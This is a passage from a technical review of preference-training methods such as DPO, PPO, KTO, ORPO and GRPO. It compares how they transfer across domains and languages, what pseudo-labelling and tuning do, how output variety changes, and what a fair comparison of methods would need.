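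The new pairs came from a strong teacher as well as from the target domain, so either could have contributed to the improvement. To separate these effects, Karouzos and colleagues had the teacher supply answers for the source domain instead. DPO on those pairs reached 62.88% on news, compared with 78.50% for pairs from the target domain. The original score was 58.09%, so the better teacher accounts for about 5 points and the change of domain for a further 16.

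The amount of data mattered much less. The news dataset has 287,000 articles, three times the number of Reddit pairs, so its size might have explained the gain. Using fewer articles is the obvious way to test this.

 

Training on a tenth of the synthetic data, which is fewer pairs than the Reddit set contains, barely changed the results on news:

| Method | All synthetic data | A tenth |
|---|---|---|
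| SFT | 83.37 | 83.68 |
| DPO | 78.50 | 77.08 |
| KTO | 83.01 | 84.38 |
| ORPO | 82.38 | 82.58 |

The win rates probably overstate how well pseudo-labelling works. Its pairs train a model to favour the teacher's style over the human-written answer, and the win rate measures how often GPT-5-nano picks the model's answer over a human-written one. When Karouzos and colleagues checked 200 synthetic pairs, GPT-5-nano picked the teacher's answer in 96.5% of the news pairs and 97.5% of the cooking pairs. A model that copies the teacher will therefore get a high win rate, whether or not news readers would like its summaries better.

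Pseudo-labelling also worked less well in several other cases. On cooking questions, OLMo scored 66.74% after SFT on the teacher's answers and 66.68% after SFT on the human-written ones. PPO on Llama gained less than two points on news. Its effect on Reddit summaries is unclear, because the paper's table gives a win rate of 71.87%, but its text gives 31.87% and calls this a collapse.

More worryingly, on one of the two base models in the safety transfer, DPO undid the safety gains from pseudo-labelled training. This may be because the teacher was told to give substantive, informative replies instead of bare refusals, so wherever the original answer was a bare refusal, the preference pair rewards saying more. SFT only imitates the teacher's reply, but DPO can push the model much further in that direction when the difference is consistent. Nobody has confirmed this explanation, but a developer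 who uses pseudo-labels for safety should test the model again after the preference stage.

### The cost in variety

Kirk and colleagues found that PPO makes a model's answers more alike. They sampled 16 summaries of each text and measured how much the summaries differed. Summaries of the same text were much more similar in wording and meaning after PPO than after SFT. Summaries of different texts also became more alike, but less so. A stronger KL penalty lowered both the quality and the variety of the summaries.

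Karouzos and colleagues repeated these measurements on news articles for all their methods. Semantic variety in the table is one minus the average similarity between embeddings of summaries of the same article, so 0.07 means an average similarity of 0.93.

| Method on Llama | News win rate, Reddit data only | Semantic variety | News win rate, pseudo-labels | Semantic variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
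| SFT | 36.07 | 0.46 | 83.37 | 0.07 |
| DPO | 58.09 | 0.24 | 78.50 | 0.07 |
| KTO | 51.10 | 0.41 | 83.01 | 0.07 |
| ORPO | 35.30 | 0.32 | 82.38 | 0.08 |
| PPO | 59.69 | 0.21 | 61.42 | 0.22 |
| GRPO | 58.78 | 0.35 | 80.19 | 0.25 |

With pseudo-labels, SFT and the offline methods lost nearly all their semantic variety. Some loss is welcome in summarisation, since 16 accurate summaries of one article should say much the same thing, and the summaries also contradicted one another less. But summaries of unrelated articles also followed a single template. Those of pieces about food trends, Greek tourism and the rules of football all began by stating what the article discusses, then reported what its author argues or advises. This repetition would be a greater drawback in fiction or brainstorming.

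Karouzos and colleagues describe a trade-off between transfer and variety, and recommend online methods where variety matters. Their results support GRPO more than online methods in general. With Reddit data only, PPO had the lowest variety of any method, while GRPO matched DPO's win rate on news with noticeably more variety. With pseudo-labels, GRPO's win rate was about three points lower than SFT's, but its semantic variety was more than three times as high.

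That last result is surprising, because GRPO started from a model fine-tuned on the teacher's answers, and such a model had a variety of only 0.07. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the result to exploration during online training. But sampling new answers doesn't by itself make a policy more varied, and PPO also samples new answers. The result should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

*Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* also provides evidence against a strict trade-off. It reports that, for DPO and similar methods, a slightly lower probability for the preferred answers tends to make outputs more varied and improve performance on unfamiliar prompts. Training harder on the recorded pairs can therefore reduce both variety and transfer.

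### A cooking answer from an engineer

Win rates can also hide a poor fit with the new domain. Someone on the cooking forum asked why recipes put chopped vegetables under a roasting turkey. Llama, trained with DPO on engineering answers, wrote about fat running off the pan, smoke and the risk of an oven fire. Models trained on cooking answers wrote about stock, gravy and flavour. GPT-5-nano tended to rate both kinds of answer as helpful.

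Karouzos and colleagues therefore judged the cooking answers again, telling the judge to act as a culinary expert and to mark down engineering jargon. The scores of models trained only on engineering fell by 3 to 4 points, a small change but at least as large as most of the gaps on this transfer. On Llama, a drop of this size would turn DPO's gap from slightly negative to roughly 3 points. The researchers named the fault they suspected in the new instructions, so the result shows that the judge can detect it, but not how much it would bother people who cook.

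A human check only modestly supports using GPT-5-nano as the judge. Three volunteers compared 60 pairs of answers from each forum. They agreed with GPT-5-nano between 62% and 80% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another. Chance explains much of this agreement. For the volunteer who agreed with the judge on 80% of cooking pairs, the reported kappa of 0.30 (a measure of agreement beyond chance) implies that chance alone would have produced about 71% agreement. The volunteers were also not required to know about cooking or engineering, so they may have missed the same faults as the judge.

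### Other languages and other datasets

All these transfers were in English, and the models had seven or eight billion parameters. Testing in another language is also useful because translation can keep the content of a pair the same. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) trained reward models on English pairs from three Reddit forums and tested them on machine translations into Korean, Thai and Chinese. Average accuracy over the nine combinations of forum and language was 62%, which is still low, against 56% for the base model. The gain ranged from zero for science questions in Korean to 17 points for simple explanations in Chinese.

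*Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) found something similar with the implicit reward. A model that had learned preferences in English could score answers usefully in most other languages, but how useful its scores were depended heavily on how good it already was at the language. Preference training therefore seems to transfer less well to the model's weaker languages, where it is more needed.

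Translated preference pairs leave out any differences in what speakers of each language prefer. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026), for example, translates 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs into each of five languages, including Swahili and Bengali. Every language then has the same prompts, answers and labels. This makes the comparison clean, but it assumes that speakers of all five languages want what GPT-4 preferred in English.

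English may not be the best training language for transfer to other languages. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) studies GRPO for reasoning, so its findings apply only indirectly to preference pairs. Much of the improvement from training in one language carried over to others, and Bengali was the best source language for Chinese in two Qwen3 models. Performance in Swahili and Telugu improved more with training data in the language itself.

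Even within one language, a reward model can fail when the dataset changes. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trained strong models on preference labels from weaker ones and found that the strong models could look successful on the training dataset but still fail on others. The paper links this to fine-tuning that shifts a model's internal representations towards features of the source dataset, at the expense of features that hold more widely.

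Preference pairs from several domains might reduce this problem, because a feature that predicts preferences in all of them is more likely to work in a new one. Karouzos and colleagues mixed domains only during SFT, and their human preference pairs always came from a single domain. The mixtures built by Djuhera and colleagues and by Corrado and colleagues span several tasks, but their benchmarks mostly test those same tasks. A direct test would keep one domain out of training, hold the number of pairs constant, and vary how many other domains the pairs come from.

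## Comparisons of methods across many datasets

A developer has to choose both a dataset and a method, but most experiments vary only one. The few that vary both suggest that the dataset usually matters more. They also show that the best method on one dataset is often not the best on another, and that unequal tuning may explain some of the largest reported gaps.

### Fourteen datasets and two methods

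In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much the data, method, reward model and prompts each contribute to performance. They started from Tulu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and trained it with DPO on each of 14 datasets, counting two versions of UltraFeedback separately. The starting model averaged 56.8 over tests of six kinds of ability. After DPO, the averages ranged from 51.5 with 2024 Chatbot Arena votes to 61.0 with UltraFeedback.

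They then compared DPO with PPO on five of the datasets, after cutting the larger ones to 60,908 pairs. Both methods used the same labelled pairs and prompts. PPO had the higher average score on all five.

| Change | Effect on the average score |
|---|---|
| Worst to best of the five datasets, with either method | +6.3 |
| Averaging UltraFeedback's separate ratings instead of using its overall rating (DPO) | +0.7 |
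| DPO to PPO on the same dataset | +0.1 to +1.2 |
| 13B to 70B reward model, both trained on UltraFeedback | +0.6 |
| Five more datasets for the reward model | −0.6 (13B), −1.0 (70B) |
| More mathematics and code prompts for PPO | −0.3 to −0.7 |

The five datasets ranked in the same order under both methods. UltraFeedback beat second-placed Nectar by 2.6 points with DPO and 3.5 with PPO, so even the choice between the two best datasets mattered more than the choice of method.

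However, the size of the dataset effect depends on which tests are included. Chatbot Arena came last of the five datasets because training on it with DPO lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3. Without the safety tests, it would have come second, and the range across datasets would have been 5.2 points. PPO's lead on this dataset also came entirely from safety, where it scored 79.4. On the other five kinds of ability, DPO was ahead by 0.9 points on average.

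Ivison and colleagues trained DPO on both the full and the reduced datasets, so their results also show the effect of size. Cutting StackExchange from 500,000 pairs to 60,908 lowered the average by 1.1 points. Smaller cuts to Nectar and HH-RLHF lowered it by 0.8 and 0.3. The full UltraFeedback dataset has only 60,908 pairs, so its lead doesn't come from size.

Better reward models helped PPO less than you would expect from their test scores. Training the 13B reward model on more datasets raised its RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy trained with it was slightly worse. The clearest gain was in mathematics, where the GSM8K score rose from 46% to 62% with a 70B reward model and prompts from GSM8K's training set. With the 13B reward model trained on UltraFeedback, PPO did worse using such prompts than using UltraFeedback's own.

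The relative importance of these choices can change with the starting model. On Llama 3 8B, PPO beat DPO by 0.8 points in the paper's table, although the text gives the opposite order. But adding mathematics and code prompts lowered the average by 6.9 points, compared with 0.4 in the equivalent Llama 2 experiment, and left the model worse than before preference training.

### PPO and DPO on chat, safety and code

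Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, found much larger differences between DPO and PPO. They trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF and scored its answers with a reward model that was not used in training. PPO averaged 0.718, DPO 0.611 and the SFT model 0.532. GPT-4 judged PPO's answer better on 42 of 100 prompts and DPO's better on 30.

On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, a 34B model trained with PPO solved 22.4% of the problems, the SFT model 15.2%, and the DPO model none. The DPO result looks like a failed training run, since the model produced many meaningless snippets. PPO also had better feedback than preference labels usually provide, because its reward came from running each program on test cases. It therefore had no learned reward model whose mistakes it could exploit.

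The two methods also received different amounts of tuning. For DPO, Xu and colleagues varied the batch size and tried a few values of β, but kept one learning rate. For PPO, they found three changes that helped: normalising the advantages, using much larger batches, and slowly updating the reference model during training. On the introductory problems in APPS, another programming dataset, these changes raised the 34B model's success rate from 18.0% to 44.4%. The SFT model solved 38.6%, and iterative DPO, which makes new pairs from the model's own answers, solved 34.2%, so PPO would have come last without the changes. On HH-RLHF, however, PPO scored 0.706 even without them, so tuning doesn't explain its lead there.

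The starting model also affected the size of PPO's lead over DPO. When a 13B code model went straight from pre-training to preference training, PPO solved 13.8% of APPS problems and DPO 0.24%. With an SFT stage first, PPO solved 15.1% and DPO 12.8%.

Removing some of the preference pairs reversed the ranking of PPO and DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF. With all the pairs, PPO's answers were safe 99.5% of the time and DPO's 71.8%. After Xu and colleagues removed every pair in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe, DPO's answers were safe 95.8% of the time and PPO's 94.9%, and DPO also scored higher on helpfulness (−2.86 against −8.04). Every remaining pair contrasted a safe answer with an unsafe one, so the reward model learned only about safety, and the PPO policy often refused to answer. The two methods seem to have started from different SFT models here, so the comparison needs repeating.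 The result still conflicts with the paper's claim that PPO wins in all cases.

Using only a helpfulness subset of HH-RLHF reduced PPO's gain over the SFT model from 0.186 to 0.070 and DPO's from 0.083 to 0.012. The subset is both narrower and smaller than the full dataset, so the experiment can't separate the effects of narrowness and size.

### Online and offline training with the same loss

PPO and DPO differ in their loss and in where the answers they train on come from. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) isolated the second difference in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* by using the IPO loss for both online and offline training. Their four datasets covered summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations.

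An 11-billion-parameter preference model relabelled every pair. Offline training used these pairs directly, while online training used them to train a smaller preference model, which then compared new answers from the policy. The policies had 770 million parameters in the main experiments. At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, online training generally gave a higher win rate, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. The researchers tuned the offline settings for these experiments but not the online ones, so unequal tuning is unlikely to explain the gap.

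They tested five possible explanations:

| Proposed explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training covers more answers | Save all the pairs from an online run, shuffle them, and train offline on them | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The offline answers are too poor | Train offline on answers from the finished online policy | Win rates stayed low |
| Offline policies are worse at ranking answers | Compare ranking accuracy with win rate | Offline policies ranked the original pairs better but wrote worse answers |
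| The loss is at fault because it contrasts two answers | Imitate only the better answer in each pair | The gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The models are too small | Train policies with up to 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly but remained |

The shuffling test is the most informative. Both runs used the same pairs and loss, and differed only in order. Coverage alone therefore can't explain the advantage of online training with IPO, which limits how far the coverage theorems apply. But coverage explained the results better in other settings. When the policy only imitated the better answer, offline training on the shuffled pairs did about as well as online training. With IPO, larger policies also narrowed the gap between shuffled and online training on two of the three datasets. Tang and colleagues therefore rejected the coverage explanation mainly for small models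 trained with IPO.

Offline training improved most reliably when at least one answer in each pair came from the SFT model or a model close to it. Pairs from much better policies gave worse results. This seems to contradict Pan and colleagues' finding that the quality of the chosen answers matters most, but quality was not the only difference between the pairs. When the finished online policy wrote both answers, they were also unlike what the SFT model would write and probably contained little contrast.

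The experiment is a limited guide to real use because the same model acted as both labeller and judge, and the researchers tested the policies on training prompts.

### Eight offline losses after tuning

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared eight offline losses after making their training procedures more alike. Every method started from a model that had already had SFT. This included ORPO and a related loss called ASFT, which normally combine SFT with preference training. The team also gave both losses a β:

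$$L_{\mathrm{ORPO}}^{\beta} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, o_w - \beta\, o_l\big) \qquad\qquad L_{\mathrm{ASFT}}^{\beta} = -\log \sigma(\beta\, o_w) - \log \sigma(-\beta\, o_l)$$

where *o* is the log of an answer's odds.

Adding a separate SFT stage and tuning β both had large effects. On UltraFeedback with Llama 3.1 8B, the SFT stage raised ORPO's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 14.8% to 24.1%, compared with 23.4% for DPO. On Reddit summaries, tuning β raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points.

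For each method and dataset, the team tried at least six values of β, usually with three or four learning rates, and reported the best result. The mathematics scores below are average success rates on six tests with checkable answers.

| Loss | Reddit summaries, Llama 3B | Arena-Hard after UltraFeedback, Llama 8B | Mathematics, Qwen 7B | Mathematics, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 35.6 | 2.6 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
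| DPO | 91.2 | 19.0 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | 91.4 | 19.1 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | 91.6 | 21.5 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | 90.2 | 20.9 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | 92.6 | 17.3 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA | 91.8 | 15.1 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 91.4 | 15.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | 87.2 | 13.5 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

The main difference that remained was between pairwise and pointwise losses. The pairwise losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores. The pointwise losses, which are the last four in the table, push each answer's score up or down separately. Every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one on Arena-Hard with the 8B model and on mathematics with the 14B model. On summaries and with the smaller mathematics model, the two groups' results overlapped.

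The ranking of the pairwise methods changed with the data. SimPO had the highest Arena-Hard score but the lowest mathematics score at both sizes. Its lead on Arena-Hard is within the margin of error, which is about two points either way for each score. On the 14B mathematics tests, it scored 1.3 points below DPO, a gap much larger than the variation the team measured between random seeds.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of a model's capacity. Suppose both answers to the dough question are decent, with scores of 3 and 2. At β = 1, a pairwise loss like DPO's pushes the better answer up and the other down with an equal force of 0.27. ASFT pushes the better answer up with a force of only 0.05 and the other down with 0.88. ASFT therefore mostly lowers the scores for that prompt, which does little to improve the ranking.

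As predicted, in a simulation with very small networks, pairwise losses ranked more pairs correctly when both answers to some prompts had raised scores, but only in those of intermediate size. The evidence from language models is weaker, because the team's measure of this effect matched the prediction for the 8B model but gave mixed results for the 3B model. The comparison also leaves out KTO, which scores answers separately and might have the same weakness.

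### Which method led on which data

The table below lists the leading method in several experiments. The results from Karouzos and colleagues are for the source domain. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Training data | Model and test | Leader | Runner-up | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Tulu 2 13B, average of six abilities | PPO, 57.9 | DPO, 57.8 | Ivison and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF | Llama 2 7B, reward score | PPO, 0.718 | Iterative DPO, 0.678 | Xu and colleagues |
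| UltraFeedback | Tulu 2 13B, average of six abilities | PPO, 62.2 | DPO, 61.0 | Ivison and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback | Llama 3.1 8B, Arena-Hard | SimPO, 21.5 | ORPO, 20.9 | Gorbatovski and colleagues |
| Reddit summaries | Llama 3.2 3B, win rate | APO-Zero, 92.6 | NCA, 91.8 | Gorbatovski and colleagues |
| Reddit summaries | Llama 3.1 8B, win rate | DPO, 89.9 | KTO, 81.1 | Karouzos and colleagues |
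| Reddit summaries | OLMo-3-7B, win rate | ORPO, 67.3 | GRPO, 51.1 | Karouzos and colleagues |
| Mathematics | Qwen 2.5 14B, six tests | DPO, 32.8 | ORPO, 32.8 | Gorbatovski and colleagues |
| APPS programs | Code Llama 34B, introductory problems | PPO, 44.4 | SFT, 38.6 | Xu and colleagues |

No method does best in every comparison, and several of the differences between methods are too small to be meaningful. Two of the teams found that PPO did best in their experiments, but neither compared it with SimPO, ORPO or KTO.

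The Reddit results also show how much one method's score can vary between experiments. ORPO trailed DPO by 29 points on Llama when Karouzos and colleagues compared them, but by only 1 point when Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned both methods. The experiments used different models and judges, so tuning may not explain the whole change.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares several ways of choosing which answers to pair, and trains on the resulting datasets with DPO, IPO and SimPO. One dataset, DeltaQwen, apparently follows Geng and colleagues' recipe of preferring a larger model's answers to a smaller one's. It worked well with DPO but poorly with IPO and SimPO. Random pairs and the original UltraFeedback pairs did much better with IPO and SimPO than with DPO, but only when the dataset was large.

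The paper attributes the poor results to DeltaQwen's lack of variety, and describes IPO and SimPO as more sensitive to drift. That fits the earlier concern that SimPO needs varied data because its loss has no reference model. But IPO's loss does have one, so the lack of a reference model can't be the whole explanation. Two of the paper's own selection rules stayed among the best with all three losses, which suggests that some datasets are safer choices when the method hasn't been decided.

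### Why rankings change

Tuning is probably the most common reason. These are the values of β that worked best for Gorbatovski and colleagues:

| Loss | Reddit summaries, Llama 3B | UltraFeedback, Llama 8B | Mathematics, Qwen 7B | Mathematics, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| IPO | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| SimPO | 0.5 | 1.0 | 20 | 20 |
| ORPO | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

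DPO's common β of 0.1 was best for the smaller mathematics model but 33 times the best value for UltraFeedback, 0.003. If the log-ratios of two answers differ by 100, which is possible for long answers, a β of 0.1 gives a margin of 10. The pair's weight, σ(−margin), is then almost zero, so the pair contributes very little to training. With a β of 0.003, the margin is 0.3 and the weight is still 0.43. A researcher who uses 0.1 for both datasets may therefore conclude that DPO suits mathematics better than chat.

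Even closely related losses need separate tuning. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) reduces SimPO and ORPO to the same general form. Yet on the mathematics data with the 7B model, SimPO did best with a β of 20 and ORPO with 0.001.

The choice of starting model can affect comparisons because methods differ in how much they rely on earlier training. Gorbatovski and colleagues varied the amount of SFT data from 1% to 100% of a chat dataset. ASFT beat ORPO and SimPO at 3% but did worse than both with the full data. All the methods reached at least 95% of their final performance with about a tenth of the SFT data, so the starting model mainly affects comparisons when it has had very little SFT.

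Answer length can change how methods rank, both through the training loss and through the evaluation. Suppose the chosen answer has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01, DPO's two log-ratios rise by 2 and 1, so the margin grows even though the model hasn't learned to tell the answers apart. SimPO averages over tokens, so its margin stays the same. The two losses can therefore respond differently to a dataset whose chosen answers are longer. In one experiment, ORPO scored lower than DPO on AlpacaEval, 17.8% to 20.0%, but higher on the length-controlled version, 24.1% to 23.4%.

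The format of the feedback can also favour one method. A website that records whether users liked individual answers may have few prompts with both a good and a bad answer. KTO can use every rating, whereas DPO can use only prompts with such a pair. A benchmark made entirely of pairs removes this advantage.

Offline methods do better when the answers in the training data resemble those of the model being trained. On HH-RLHF, Xu and colleagues closed about 63% of the gap between DPO and PPO with iterative DPO. A reward model labelled the new pairs, so the improvement may come partly from its labels.

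### What a fair test needs

A fair comparison of methods would train each one on every dataset, from more than one starting model. Testing one method on several datasets, or several methods on one, can't show whether the ranking of methods changes with the data. Djuhera and colleagues limited their five-dataset comparison to DPO because, they note, data requirements depend heavily on the method.

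Each method should get the same number of tuning runs on each dataset. Suppose two methods are equally good and random variation gives their scores a standard deviation of one point. The best of 24 runs will on average score about 1.9 points above the true mean, and the best of 7 about 1.4 points. The method with 24 runs would then appear half a point better only because it had more attempts. Choosing the settings on one set of prompts and reporting results on another removes this bias, but the method with more runs may still end up with better settings.

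Dataset size and variety need separate experiments. To test variety, an experimenter could draw 20,000 pairs from one task, then the same total from four tasks and from sixteen, with the same models writing the answers and the same labeller judging them. Testing size would mean changing only the number of pairs while keeping the mix of tasks fixed. Some runs should also keep the number of updates equal.

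Comparing online and offline methods requires further controls. Both should use the same labelled pairs, as in the experiments by Ivison and colleagues, and the results should report the extra compute that online training uses. Comparing policies at the same KL divergence, as Tang and colleagues did, helps to distinguish a better method from one that only trained for longer.

Repeated runs are especially important for detecting a change in the ranking. PPO led DPO by 1.2 points on UltraFeedback and by 0.1 on HH-RLHF, a change of 1.1 points that combines four scores. If each score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs, the standard error of the change is 1.0 point with a single run of each. An experimenter would need four runs of each to reduce the standard error to 0.5 and distinguish a 1.1-point change from chance.

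Testing offline methods across many datasets would take a lot of compute, but not a prohibitive amount. Five methods and six datasets make 30 combinations. With 12 tuning runs and three final runs for each, the test would take 450 runs. Gorbatovski and colleagues needed three to six hours on eight GPUs for each run, so the total would be between 450 and 900 GPU-days. Their study took about 651 GPU-days.
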